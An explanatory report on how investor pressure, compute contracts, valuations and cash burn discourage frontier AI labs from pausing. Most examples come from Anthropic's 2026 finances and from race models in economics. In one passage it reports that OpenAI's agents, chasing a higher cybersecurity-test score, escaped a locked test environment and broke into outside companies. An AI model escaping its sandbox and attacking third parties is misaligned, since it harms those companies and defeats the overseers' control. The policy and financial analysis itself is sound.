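# How investors, cash burn and fundraising discourage AI companies from slowing down, compared with the pressures on states

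## What frontier labs cost to run and what a pause would ask of them

A frontier lab is a company that trains artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the most capable level. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, are independent companies. Other labs are part of larger firms. Alphabet owns Google DeepMind, Elon Musk's SpaceX owns xAI, and Meta has its own AI group. In 2026 the heads of several labs said publicly that AI development should go more slowly than it could. Restraint here means any choice by a company or a state to develop or release AI more slowly than it could, for the sake of safety.

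Many people in the industry doubt that one company can hold back on its own, partly because of money. A lab spends heavily on a model long before anyone pays to use it, and independent labs have often relied on outside investors to cover the gap. Governments with AI programs have no shareholders, but their budgets, contractors and voters can make stopping hard in other ways.

### Where the money comes from and where it goes

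Customers pay a lab by subscription or by the token, which is a word or piece of a word that the model reads or writes. Investors buy newly issued shares, giving the lab cash it never has to repay in exchange for part of its ownership. Lenders must be repaid with interest on fixed dates, regardless of sales. A lab inside a larger firm can also draw on the parent's profits, which at Google and Meta come mostly from advertising. Some backers have more than one role. Microsoft, for example, is both an investor in OpenAI and its partner. Buntz (2026) reported in *Anthropic floats a pause on AI development* that a Microsoft executive put the company's spending on the partnership at more than $100 billion, including operating costs.

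Labs then spend much of the money on computing power, or compute, meaning specialized chips, the data centers that house them and the electricity to run them. They use compute to train new models and to run finished ones for customers, which is called serving or inference. A lab pays the whole cost of training before the model earns anything, while the cost of serving rises and falls with use. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, called the two together "a really big upfront cost". Labs also have to pay their staff.

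According to Buntz, Anthropic had revenue of $4.8 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and told investors to expect $10.9 billion in the second, with an operating profit (revenue minus running costs) of about $559 million. That would be its first profitable quarter, with a margin of about 5%. Buntz's magazine, R&D World, put Anthropic's research and development spending for the two quarters at $9.74 billion, or about three-fifths of revenue over that period. So a lab that looks barely profitable may be earning well on its current models and spending the proceeds on developing new ones.

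Three finance terms recur in arguments about pausing. Cash burn is how much more cash a company spends than it takes in over a given period. Runway is how long its cash will last at the expected rate of burn, so a company with $20 billion in cash that burns $10 billion a year has a runway of two years. A compute commitment is a contract to buy or lease computing capacity for years ahead, and the lab owes much of the price whether or not it uses the capacity.

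A valuation is the price of a whole company, calculated from the price of its newest or traded shares. By early June 2026 Anthropic had raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion. The new cash was about 7 percent of that valuation, and the rest was what all the other shares would be worth if they sold at the same price. If a company has to sell new shares for less than in its previous sale, which investors call a down round, everyone who bought or accepted shares at the old price is poorer on paper. Anthropic had also filed a confidential draft for an initial public offering, the first sale of a company's shares on a stock exchange. Daniela Amodei explained the filing by saying that frontier companies would keep needing capital and that public markets were a suitable way to raise it.

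### Four acts that go by the name of a pause

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed a delay that reporters described in two ways. Stanton (2026) wrote in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Anthropic had moved the training of its next model from November to January. Eadicicco (2026) wrote in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that it had paused the general release of new advanced models. A lab that trains later will usually release later too, but the two actions have different costs for the lab, and people confuse them with two other actions.

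Halting training cuts a lab's spending without reducing its revenue at first. The lab keeps selling its existing models and saves as much as its compute contracts allow. It loses revenue later if rivals release better models and customers switch. From here on, "pause" on its own means a temporary halt to training more capable models. A pause is unilateral if one lab stops while its rivals continue, and industry-wide if all the leading labs stop together. OpenAI gave a small example of a unilateral pause in July 2026, when its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that a security breach had forced the company to pause its own training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

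Pacing means slowing capability improvements without halting training. It affects both spending and revenue, but less than a halt would. The lab spreads its training costs over a longer time and waits longer for the revenue from better models. It also takes on new expenses, such as monitoring and safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use), which Altman has said "have significant costs".

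Delaying a release is financially the most awkward of the four. The lab has already paid for training, so a delay saves little beyond the cost of serving the new model, and it postpones the revenue. A delay may also do less for safety than it seems to, because the lab's researchers can keep using the unreleased model to build the next one. In 2026, US officials examined what GPT-5.6 could do, and OpenAI then had to postpone the model's general release and divide access to it into restricted tiers (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

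Withdrawing a product immediately cuts both its revenue and the cost of serving it. Nolan reported that Anthropic suspended two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks in 2026 to comply with export controls. Both that suspension and the GPT-5.6 delay came under government pressure, so they are weak evidence of what a lab would choose for itself.

### How slowing down became a live question in 2026

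Anthropic opened the year's debate on June 4 with *When AI builds itself*, a statement about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building better AI systems. The company disclosed that Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May. Its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though the company thought this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. Anthropic concluded that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development, and said it expected to take part if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same.

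Anthropic argued that a credible pause needs several well-resourced labs in several countries to stop under the same terms, with agreement on what triggers the pause, what lifts it and who decides. Each lab must also be able to check on the others, which is hard because a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo and whoever cheats could take the lead. The company conceded that one lab could pause alone immediately, but said this "would change who the front-runner is" and achieve little else. The same week, OpenAI said that decisions about the pace of AI should not rest with any one lab, company or interest group (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

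In July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test, had escaped a locked test environment, reached the internet and broken into at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. A week later, on July 28, employees of the leading labs published a petition called "Pacing the Frontier", which Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories wrote that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

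The petition opened with 1,224 names and had 1,324 by August 2, when Willison (2026) wrote about it. By one count that Mowshowitz quotes, about one in ten Anthropic employees had signed on the first day, compared with 3.3 percent at OpenAI and 1.9 percent at Google and DeepMind. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the petition.

Dario Amodei went further in mid-September. In Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed: AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because AI was helping to build it, and the Hugging Face break-in showed what a more capable swarm of agents might do. He was explicit that "pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress". His plan had three steps:

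1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators continuing access to its work, much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some forms of this are legally difficult and need government support.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

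Anthropic committed only to the first step. That step requires a lab to provide some desks and laptops and give up a good deal of privacy, but it need not delay any models. The second and third steps, which would delay models, depended on others. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would allow time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which implies that uncoordinated pacing might well sacrifice some.

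*Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) reports that three rival chief executives publicly agreed with Dario Amodei. Altman said progress should be slower than it otherwise could be and that pacing would be well worth its cost. Musk wrote "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was right but the details needed work. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells the labs their chips, refused to join them.

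The essay's sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), appeared on November 30. In it, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and set out five principles for a law. As Stanton summarizes them, companies would have to assess risks whenever they begin training a frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and the government could block a release or a training run. Embedded evaluators would become compulsory. A "speed limit" would prevent full recursive self-improvement, perhaps through a waiting period before a much stronger model may work on its successors. A further rule would moderate the pace of the whole industry.

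Anthropic also took two steps that, unlike the September commitment, slow its own work. It now waits 14 days after training a model before letting it do research to improve future models, and that wait could grow, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The second step, the training delay, will last six weeks or more, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026), which quotes TechCrunch. It applies to pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a vast body of data. Investors seem not to have minded these steps. Anthropic's shares rose on the news, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*.

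### The claim about money and the case against it

In July, Axios described the labs' position as a prisoner's dilemma: each lab does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that both slow down. In the financial version of this argument, customers and investors reward the lab with the best model. If one lab pauses, its sales weaken as rivals improve, but it still has to pay for compute and must raise new money when it has the least to show. If that money costs more, the lab can buy less compute and falls further behind. On this account, pausing is dangerous for a company, however sincere its managers are. A lab that would lose little by pausing is not in a prisoner's dilemma, and the petitioners wrote only of competitive pressure, so the claims about finance need their own evidence.

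Skeptics suspect that the argument is an excuse, or even a way to advance the interests of the company making it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Dave Karpf accepted that a race for market share and investors' cash is a recipe for the worst outcomes. But he pointed out that Amodei's company was winning that race, had been profitable for two straight quarters and was preparing to sell shares to the public. A leading company has less to lose from a general slowdown than those behind it. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) noted that the June statement and the reported filing for a share sale came a few days apart. That timing is grounds for suspicion but doesn't prove motive.

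Zuckerberg objects that every lab has the responsibility and the incentive to train at a safe pace, and can do so without waiting for anyone. Amodei's account partly supports him, since Amodei says Anthropic has many times given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, judges that the company sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts it in the near term, but not always.

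OpenAI's halt in July and Anthropic's delay in November show that a lab can interrupt its training while its rivals continue. Anthropic's delay was planned to last weeks. A year-long pause would be different because rivals would have time to release better models, and the lab might have to ask its investors for more money before the pause ended.

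## How a lab's valuation comes to depend on its place in the race

Part of a lab's price rests on products that customers already pay for, and the rest is a bet that the lab will be ahead when AI becomes far more capable. A long pause would mostly threaten the bet, so the more of the lab's value its owners attribute to that bet, the more they would expect to lose.

### A price in two parts

A simple model separates the two:

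V = B + pP

V is the lab's valuation and B is the value of its current business. P is the present value of the prize for leading in far more capable AI, meaning that investors discount the future profits because they have to wait for them. The chance that this lab wins the prize is p.

Take a lab with a valuation of $1.25 trillion. That lies between Anthropic's $965 billion in June 2026 and the $2 trillion that newspapers reported before its share sale. The other figures are assumptions, picked for easy arithmetic, and none is an estimate for a real lab:

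- The lab has revenue of $35 billion a year, and its present business is worth ten times that, so B is $350 billion. The remaining $900 billion of the price rests on the future.
- P is $6 trillion.
- p is 15 percent, because 15 percent of $6 trillion is the $900 billion that needs explaining.

Now suppose a pause cuts the lab's chance of winning from 15 percent to 10 percent. Five percentage points of $6 trillion is $300 billion, so the lab loses 24 percent of its valuation even if it keeps every customer. If a rival's victory would also make the present business worthless, the same five points could cost at most another $17.5 billion.

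Nobody can observe P or p. An outsider knows V, can only estimate B, and has to infer P × p from the difference between them. A prize of $1.8 trillion and an even chance of winning it would fit the same price. How the product splits between P and p matters little here, since a pause that cuts the lab's chance by a third removes a third of the $900 billion either way. The more important disagreements are over how much of the price is a bet on leading and how much a delay reduces a lab's chance.

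### Why the prize might be very large

A $6 trillion prize implies a winner far bigger than any existing company. In *Anthropic*, a note for the data firm PitchBook, Rolfes (2026) worked backwards from Anthropic's $965 billion valuation. He assumed that investors want a return of 12 percent a year and that growth eventually settles at 3 percent. Under those assumptions, Anthropic needs $120 billion to $135 billion of free cash flow (the cash left after running costs, taxes and capital spending) in 2030, and revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion to produce it. Scaled up to $6 trillion, his figures imply that the winner needs roughly $2.1 trillion to $2.8 trillion of revenue a year.

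Software alone is unlikely to supply that, so the case for a large P depends on a larger market. In August 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that Anthropic was preparing to tell investors that its total addressable market, the yearly revenue it would have if it made every possible sale, exceeds $30 trillion. Anthropic reportedly based the number on all the work that AI models could do, not on what companies spend on software (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's $30 trillion market size estimate*). Alex Brunicki of the investment firm Backed VC told Nolan that the market for such products is "essentially the labor market for that work output". The winner of the $6 trillion prize would have to collect 7 to 9 percent of that $30 trillion a year.

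SpaceX, which owns xAI, had already given investors a figure of $28.5 trillion. Uber's 2019 claim of a $6 trillion market, which counted every mile that people travel by car and public transport, should also make buyers wary. The newsletter writer Fred Hickey called Anthropic's $30 trillion figure absurd because the whole US economy produces $32.5 trillion a year. More fundamentally, wages are a poor guide to a lab's revenue. A customer has little reason to replace a worker with a model that costs as much, and if several labs can do the job, competition pushes the price down toward the cost of computing. Brunicki expects professional investors to treat Anthropic's figure as a kind of mission statement and to make their own forecasts from contracts and planned products. He thinks small investors are more likely to take it literally.

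The bankers' method was more sober, but it also relied on future revenue. According to the Chinese financial site 金融界's *Anthropic抛出30万亿美元TAM“超级叙事”，携“火箭式增长”冲刺2万亿美元IPO* (2026), banks were basing the price on forecast 2028 revenue of $190 billion to $200 billion instead of on current results. Anthropic will have to earn most of that revenue with models it has not built yet.

The argument that leading the race is especially valuable depends mainly on recursive self-improvement, whose end point Anthropic calls "closing the loop". A huge market alone would not favor the leader, because ten labs could share it. But if each model speeds up work on the next, a lab six months ahead of a rival on the same path stays six months ahead, while the gap between their models' capabilities keeps widening. If the leader paused for six months, it would lose both its lead and that gap.

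Anthropic made much of this argument to investors in its prospectus, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports the company's warning that it relies on Claude for much of its programming and a growing share of its research, including safety research. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that closing the loop on AI self-improvement is the core of the business plan, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. He also found that, beyond admitting outside evaluators, the company would slow down only if the whole industry did.

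METR, an outside research group that measures what AI systems can do, studied Anthropic from the inside and found evidence that the speed-up is real. According to Mowshowitz's (2026) summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration and saw no bottleneck that would stop it. Anthropic had told investors that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is a doubling of the fastest earlier rate with AI as the plausible cause. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) thinks Anthropic has already met that threshold. At double speed, a lab that pauses for six weeks gives up as much progress as it used to make in twelve.

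Both the warnings and the optimistic claims in these statements need some discounting. Lawyers list every danger they can think of in a prospectus, because shareholders may sue over one the company left out, so a warning about losing to rivals is weaker than a forecast. And invertedpassion (2026), in *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement*, points out that a company about to list its shares gains by projecting acceleration, and that Anthropic did not let METR publish many of the data points. Carpenter (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO statement*, points to a less flattering passage, in which Anthropic warns that it might recognize a sharp acceleration only after the fact. On November 18 the campaign group Future of Life Institute published *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026). Despite the warnings and the criticism, Anthropic sold its shares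 that day for more than the top of the range it had set, according to Ingram (2026), in *Things to think about as Anthropic stock goes up and/or down*.

The remaining premise is that customers gather around one supplier and stay. Rolfes reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, accounts for 54 percent of business use of AI for coding, and that companies have built it so deeply into their systems that it stays in place even when they swap the model. That could help a leader keep its market, but it would also help a lab that had paused, because its customers would be slow to leave.

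### What a delay costs in a patent race

Economists have studied contests of this kind since the 1970s, usually with a patent as the prize. In Glenn Loury's *Market Structure and Innovation* (1979), each firm pays for its research at the outset, and the more it pays, the more likely it is to make the discovery in any given month. The first firm to succeed wins the whole prize. A firm that has searched for two years is no closer to the discovery than one that has just started.

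In such a race, a firm that pauses loses only if a rival happens to finish in the meantime. Suppose the rivals together succeed at an average rate of H per year. The chance that none of them succeeds during a pause of T years is e^(−HT), so the pausing lab's own chance falls from p to p × e^(−HT). Applied to the $1.25 trillion lab, with P held at $6 trillion and p starting at 15 percent, the formula gives these losses:

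| Average wait until a rival succeeds | Six-week pause | One-year pause |
|---|---|---|
| Five years | $21 billion (1.6% of V) | $163 billion (13% of V) |
| One year | $98 billion (8% of V) | $569 billion (46% of V) |

In the original example, a lab would have to pause for two years to fall from 15 percent to 10 percent if its rivals were five years from success on average, but for only about five months if they were one year away. So anyone who thinks far more capable AI is close should expect pauses to be expensive. Anthropic's shares rose after it announced its delay of six weeks or more, which fits the top row better than the bottom one, although Dario Amodei published his proposals for the whole industry at the same time.

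In the same model, if the field as a whole moves at a fixed rate, the dollar cost of a short pause is proportional to p(1 − p), which is largest when p is one half. Two evenly matched labs therefore have the most money at stake. A strong favorite loses less because its rivals are unlikely to finish during the pause. An outsider also loses less because its valuation was small to begin with, but it loses a larger share of that valuation.

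In 1980, Tom Lee and Louis Wilde changed Loury's model so that firms pay for research as they go and stop paying when one of them wins. With this change, each firm spends more when more rivals enter, rather than less as in Loury's model. Their version suits a lab that pays for computing capacity by the month, while Loury's suits one that has bought it in advance.

Jennifer Reinganum's *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly* (1983) argues that an established firm can have less reason to hurry than a challenger. If the new invention would wipe out the old product, the incumbent gains only the difference between the new profits and its existing ones, while the challenger gains all of the new profits. In the example, the winner would gain $6 trillion minus the value of its existing $350 billion business. The effect is small when P is that large, and it grows as P shrinks toward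 B.

Progress in AI research accumulates, since labs use earlier models to help build new ones, and this makes the work of Christopher Harris and John Vickers more relevant. In their *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (1985), two firms advance step by step toward a finish line. A firm that falls far enough behind sees that it cannot win and gives up, after which the leader can proceed at its own pace. Their *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987) added luck. In that model, the firms try hardest when they are close together, and the leader tries harder than the follower.

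A delay in a race of this kind does a lab little harm if it leaves the order unchanged, so a short delay hurts most when the lab is roughly level with its rivals. A lab with a year's lead can stop for six weeks and still be more than ten months ahead. If its lead is only one month, the same pause loses it first place and may also revive a rival that was close to dropping out. A close follower that pauses risks falling too far behind to compete, while a lab that is already hopelessly behind has almost nothing to lose.

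### Is there one prize, and does one lab get it?

The leading labs are roughly level, and they keep overtaking one another. In June, Rolfes reported that Anthropic's best model scored 69.2 percent on SWE-bench Pro, a programming test, against 58.6 percent for OpenAI's. He estimated that half of such a lead disappears in six to twelve months. Mowshowitz attributes Anthropic's weaker third quarter largely to a period when its models' practical quality slipped relative to OpenAI's and others', though a seasonal dip may have played a part. Revenue still grew 45 percent that quarter, to $16.8 billion, after more than doubling the quarter before. Falling behind for a few months seems to have slowed Anthropic's growth without driving its customers away.

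That looks more like a series of races than a single one, and a lab that loses one can enter the next. If so, a lab that pauses loses a race or two, and P is much smaller than it would be if the winner kept its lead permanently. We can't settle this from the record, because people who expect a decisive lead think it will come from self-improvement, which is only now beginning. But investors who pay for a permanent lead are paying for something no lab has achieved so far.

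Open-weight models also limit how much a leading lab can earn. Their developers publish them for anyone with suitable computers to run, so a leader cannot charge much for abilities that these models also offer. Brunicki told Nolan that industry-specific models built on cheaper open systems could easily cut into Anthropic's share of its market. Rolfes is less worried, because open models from Meta and DeepSeek come without the support and integration that large customers pay for. Open models reduce the earnings a lab would give up by pausing, but they also catch up with its existing products while it waits.

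It is also unclear how much of a lab's valuation depends on winning the race. Anthropic's June valuation of $965 billion was 20.5 times its annualized revenue of $47 billion. In the same comparison by Rolfes, Databricks, which sells data software and is not racing to build the most capable model, was valued at 24.8 times revenue. If that is a normal multiple for a fast-growing company of this type, Anthropic's price included no premium for winning the race. The table applies the Databricks multiple to Rolfes's revenue figures for four labs, treats any remaining value as a bet on winning, and then removes a third of that bet, as in the original example.

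| Lab | Valuation | Annualized revenue | Share of price left as a bet | Fall in valuation if the lab loses a third of its chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $965 billion | $47 billion | None | None |
| OpenAI | $852 billion | $25–33 billion | 4–27% | 1–9% |
| xAI | $250 billion | $3.2 billion | 68% | 23% |
| Safe Superintelligence | $32 billion | None | 100% | 33% |

Judged against Databricks' multiple of about 21 times sales, the valuations of the labs with the most revenue depend least on their place in the race. Safe Superintelligence sells nothing, so its whole valuation is a bet. But Databricks' multiple is itself a product of the AI boom. Nolan recalls that in October 1999, shortly before the crash, 199 internet companies had a combined value of $450 billion on sales of $21 billion, which is also about 21 times sales. If Databricks' multiple were lower, sales would explain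 less of the valuation of every lab that has revenue.

If P is small, a lab loses little by losing its place, but a pause still has a cost. Investors who pay a multiple above 20 are already counting on years of rapid growth, and the lab may need new models to deliver it. In *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) calculated what a buyer of Anthropic at $2 trillion would earn over ten years. If next year's revenue is about $193 billion and growth then matches Alphabet's best decade, the buyer earns 11.4 to 13.9 percent a year. If next year's revenue is $82 billion, the same later growth yields 2.2 to 4.5 percent a year, less than a US government bond.

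That is a large loss for one slow year, and it does not depend on any reward for coming first. It does assume that the lab never makes up the lost growth. Under the milder assumption that a one-year pause delays all of the lab's growth by a year, the $1.25 trillion lab would lose about $134 billion, or 11 percent of its valuation, at the 12 percent return that Rolfes assumes. A six-week delay would reduce its valuation by a little over 1 percent.

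## Compute contracts and cash burn during a pause

A lower valuation is a loss on paper, which a lab can tolerate as long as it can pay its bills. The largest bill is compute, and a lab that stopped training would still owe much of it, while its customers could leave at short notice.

### What a lab signs when it buys compute

Most of what outsiders know about these contracts comes from Anthropic, which had to describe them before it could sell shares to the public. Its largest cloud deals set multi-year minimums on its spending. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) puts the minimum at $121.3 billion for Google, or about $16.5 billion a year, and at $110 billion for Amazon. Anthropic must also pay Microsoft at least $47.2 billion by June 2033. Some of the long-term contracts are take-or-pay, meaning that Anthropic pays the minimum even if it doesn't use the capacity, according to EconoTimes'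 *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

Anthropic also leases chips. In October, a group of banks and the investment firm Blackstone agreed to fund a new company that will buy Broadcom's chips and lease them to Anthropic from 2027. Dina (2026) reported in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* that Broadcom will cover losses on the $63 billion deal if Anthropic defaults. This protects the lenders, but Anthropic still owes the rent. Cape Fear Advisors put the rent under Anthropic's lease arrangement with Broadcom at about $125.2 billion over five years. Such a lease is bad to hold through a long pause, because the lab keeps paying for chips that lose value as newer ones come out.

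The main expense Anthropic could cancel is the computing capacity it rents from SpaceX. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) describes two agreements worth up to $120.5 billion into 2029, at about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity. They bind both companies until January and March 2027, after which either company can leave on 90 days' notice. If Anthropic had begun a pause in December 2026, it would have kept paying SpaceX into the spring and then saved about $37 billion a year. But SpaceX could also end the agreements and give the capacity to another customer before Anthropic wanted to resume training.

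AI companies can postpone some spending. Under a program called Anthropic Direct, Anthropic secures space in data centers early and puts off ordering chips "until our specific compute needs are more certain". It also expects to pay $150 billion to $175 billion under arrangements with no fixed dollar amount. A paused lab could probably reduce both its chip orders and these payments, but it would still owe whatever it had promised for the buildings.

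Other contracts are less flexible than they look. About $213.8 billion of Anthropic's commitments carry either a right to terminate or a condition that must be met before the contract starts. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) gives examples in which the conditions mostly concern the supplier. Nscale, a British cloud company, must make its best efforts to find financing, and a $34.9 billion part of the deal with Lambda, another cloud company, ends if Lambda fails to secure a lease on its facility. Neither condition depends on whether Anthropic is training anything. Nearly all of the $213.8 billion also falls due after September 2027, so even a generous right to terminate would save little in the first year of a pause. A clause that suspended payments during a pause would help much more, but a lab would have to negotiate it in advance.

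A lab might also sublet capacity, if its contract allows it and another customer wants it. In June, SpaceX told the US securities regulator that Anthropic's capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers" because frontier compute was so scarce. SpaceX had a reason to say this, since it was arguing that it did not depend on Anthropic. The market has also weakened since then. By early December, a headline about unsold Nvidia servers and falling rental rates appeared above The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). Shares in CoreWeave, Nebius and IREN, which rent out AI computing, had each fallen more than 30 percent in October.

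Finally, a lab could ask its suppliers for more time. Google and Microsoft could afford to agree, because Anthropic's yearly commitment equals about 4 percent of revenue at Google's parent and 2 percent at Microsoft. Amazon and Google also own large stakes in Anthropic and would lose money if it failed. Agreeing would be harder for the smaller suppliers. Akamai's contract is worth 39 percent of its revenue each year, and Nscale's is worth about 23 times its revenue. A supplier in that position has usually borrowed against the contract, so its lenders would also have a say.

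### Which total to believe

Published totals for Anthropic's commitments range from $475 billion to nearly $900 billion because they cover different items and dates. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) gives two totals from the October prospectus, one with chip leases and one without. *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*, a Reuters report published by KSL, draws on an earlier, confidential draft. *The SEC Should Block Anthropic’s IPO to Protect the Public* (Scherer, 2026) includes only commitments that Anthropic cannot cancel.

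| Total | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $475 billion | Cloud purchases from the main partners | Kahn |
| $518 billion | Spending with six partners over a decade, most of it impossible to cancel | KSL |
| $582 billion | Commitments to Amazon, AMD, Broadcom, Google and Microsoft that Anthropic cannot cancel | Scherer |
| $750 billion | Cloud purchases plus chip leases, at most | Kahn |
| $895.4 billion | All purchase commitments and leases, including leases that have not started and deals signed after September 30 | EconoTimes |

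The lowest total includes $389.9 billion for Amazon, Google's parent, SpaceX and Microsoft together. That sum adds up only if it counts the SpaceX contracts at close to their full value. Either side can end those contracts next year, so the lowest total is not the safest to use.

The $895.4 billion figure, from the amended prospectus of November 2, is the best of the five figures because it is the most complete and Anthropic said when the money falls due. About half, $447.5 billion, is due by the end of 2030, and nearly all of the rest is due between 2031 and 2045. The most useful figure for assessing a pause is the $69.8 billion due in the twelve months after September 30, 2026. Anthropic's compute bill was running at $39 billion a year in the third quarter, so its payments are set to rise by about three-quarters even if it signs no new contracts.

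A table in the same filing shows only $29.2 billion for 2027 and $44.4 billion for 2028, but it leaves out the newest deals and leases that have not started. Cape Fear Advisors included those and counted $45.8 billion of firm long-term commitments for the year to September 2027. Another $4.3 billion is conditional or can be terminated. Subtracting both amounts from the $69.8 billion leaves $19.7 billion, which is close to what SpaceX would collect if Anthropic gave notice as early as it could. The $69.8 billion therefore probably assumes that the SpaceX contracts end in the spring.

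Scherer considers the commitments effectively debts, because Anthropic must pay whether or not it can afford to. Scherer is right about the legal duty, but Anthropic's payments, unlike loan repayments, buy computing capacity that it can use or perhaps sell.

### Customers promise much less

Anthropic's customers have made few promises of this kind. In the first nine months of 2026, 79 percent of its revenue came from customers who pay for what they use, and many can cut their use or leave with little or no notice. At the end of June, customers had contracted for about $10.8 billion of future purchases, Kahn reported. Anthropic earned more than that in the second quarter alone. The company now offers cheaper tokens to businesses that sign for several years with a fixed minimum purchase, which would close some of the gap.

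Fixed compute costs help a company while its revenue is growing. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs were roughly double its revenue in the first half of 2025, but only 55 percent of revenue a year later. The percentage fell because revenue grew faster than the cost of the capacity Anthropic had already reserved. If revenue shrank, that cost would stay fixed and the percentage would rise again.

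### What a dollar of compute earns

Anthropic said in the October prospectus that it earned more than two dollars of revenue for each dollar of compute. The figures Kahn took from the same document don't seem to match that claim. First-half revenue was $16.28 billion, while serving customers cost $2.4 billion and computing for research and future models cost $9.7 billion. Those costs total $12.1 billion, so revenue was about $1.35 per dollar spent.

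However, the $9.7 billion cannot all be compute, because EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives a smaller figure for the company's entire compute bill in those six months. The $9.7 billion is almost certainly Anthropic's total research and development spending, including researchers' pay, since Buntz's magazine had reported nearly the same amount under that heading.

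Dividing revenue by the $8.945 billion gives $1.82, still short of two dollars. The claim is true only of the second quarter, when Anthropic earned $2.08 per dollar of compute, up from about $1.40 in the first. The ratio fell to $1.72 in the third quarter. Anthropic bought $5 billion of compute at short notice that quarter, about half of its compute bill, and paid considerably more than it would have under a long contract.

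The first-half figures also give a rough idea of how much compute goes into research. Even if the $2.4 billion cost of serving customers was all compute, it made up only 27 percent of the compute bill. At least 73 percent went to training, research and other uses, such as free accounts and Anthropic's own use of Claude. This makes Anthropic's 80 percent margin a poor guide to its finances, because the margin leaves out the cost of training, as Dina (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic expects a second adjusted profit as its IPO nears*.

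Anthropic does not need new investors to get through a short pause, because it is close to breaking even and has large cash reserves. It made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third, on revenue of $17 billion (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). The loss included $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. The net loss for the first nine months was $104 billion, but nearly all of it was an accounting charge that arose because Anthropic's convertible notes, loans that turn into shares, had become more valuable. Meanwhile, its operations brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used, according to Makhana Mornings' *Anthropic results put compute contracts in focus* (2026). Mowshowitz noted in October that Anthropic still had $131 billion of the $141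 billion it had raised.

### How fast customers leave a lab that falls behind

The third quarter of 2026 was a small test of this because, according to Mowshowitz, users disliked several of Anthropic's new models just as OpenAI's Astra impressed them. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue growth fell from 144 percent in the second quarter to 47 percent in the third. The company added $5.4 billion of quarterly revenue, down from $6.8 billion the quarter before. Price cuts and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million, which explains less than half of the difference.

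Anthropic would hardly have paid extra for $5 billion of compute, though, if many of its customers had been leaving. At the end of September its net revenue retention was about 900 percent, meaning that the customers it had a year earlier were together spending nine times as much, even counting those who had left. That figure covers a whole year, most of it before the slip, so it would be slow to reflect a problem. Spending is also fairly concentrated, with about 250 customers having each spent more than $10 million over the year, and losing a few dozen of them would hurt revenue.

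Scherer thinks the leading labs' models are now so alike that a rival can quickly copy anything that sells. If he is right, customers could easily leave a paused lab. But he also thinks most businesses don't want to pay for more powerful models, and cites the lukewarm reception of Anthropic's Fable 5. In that case, a lab could sell last year's model for some time without losing much if it matched its rivals' prices. Anthropic kept releasing models throughout the third quarter, so that quarter doesn't show which effect would matter more for a lab that went a year without a better model.

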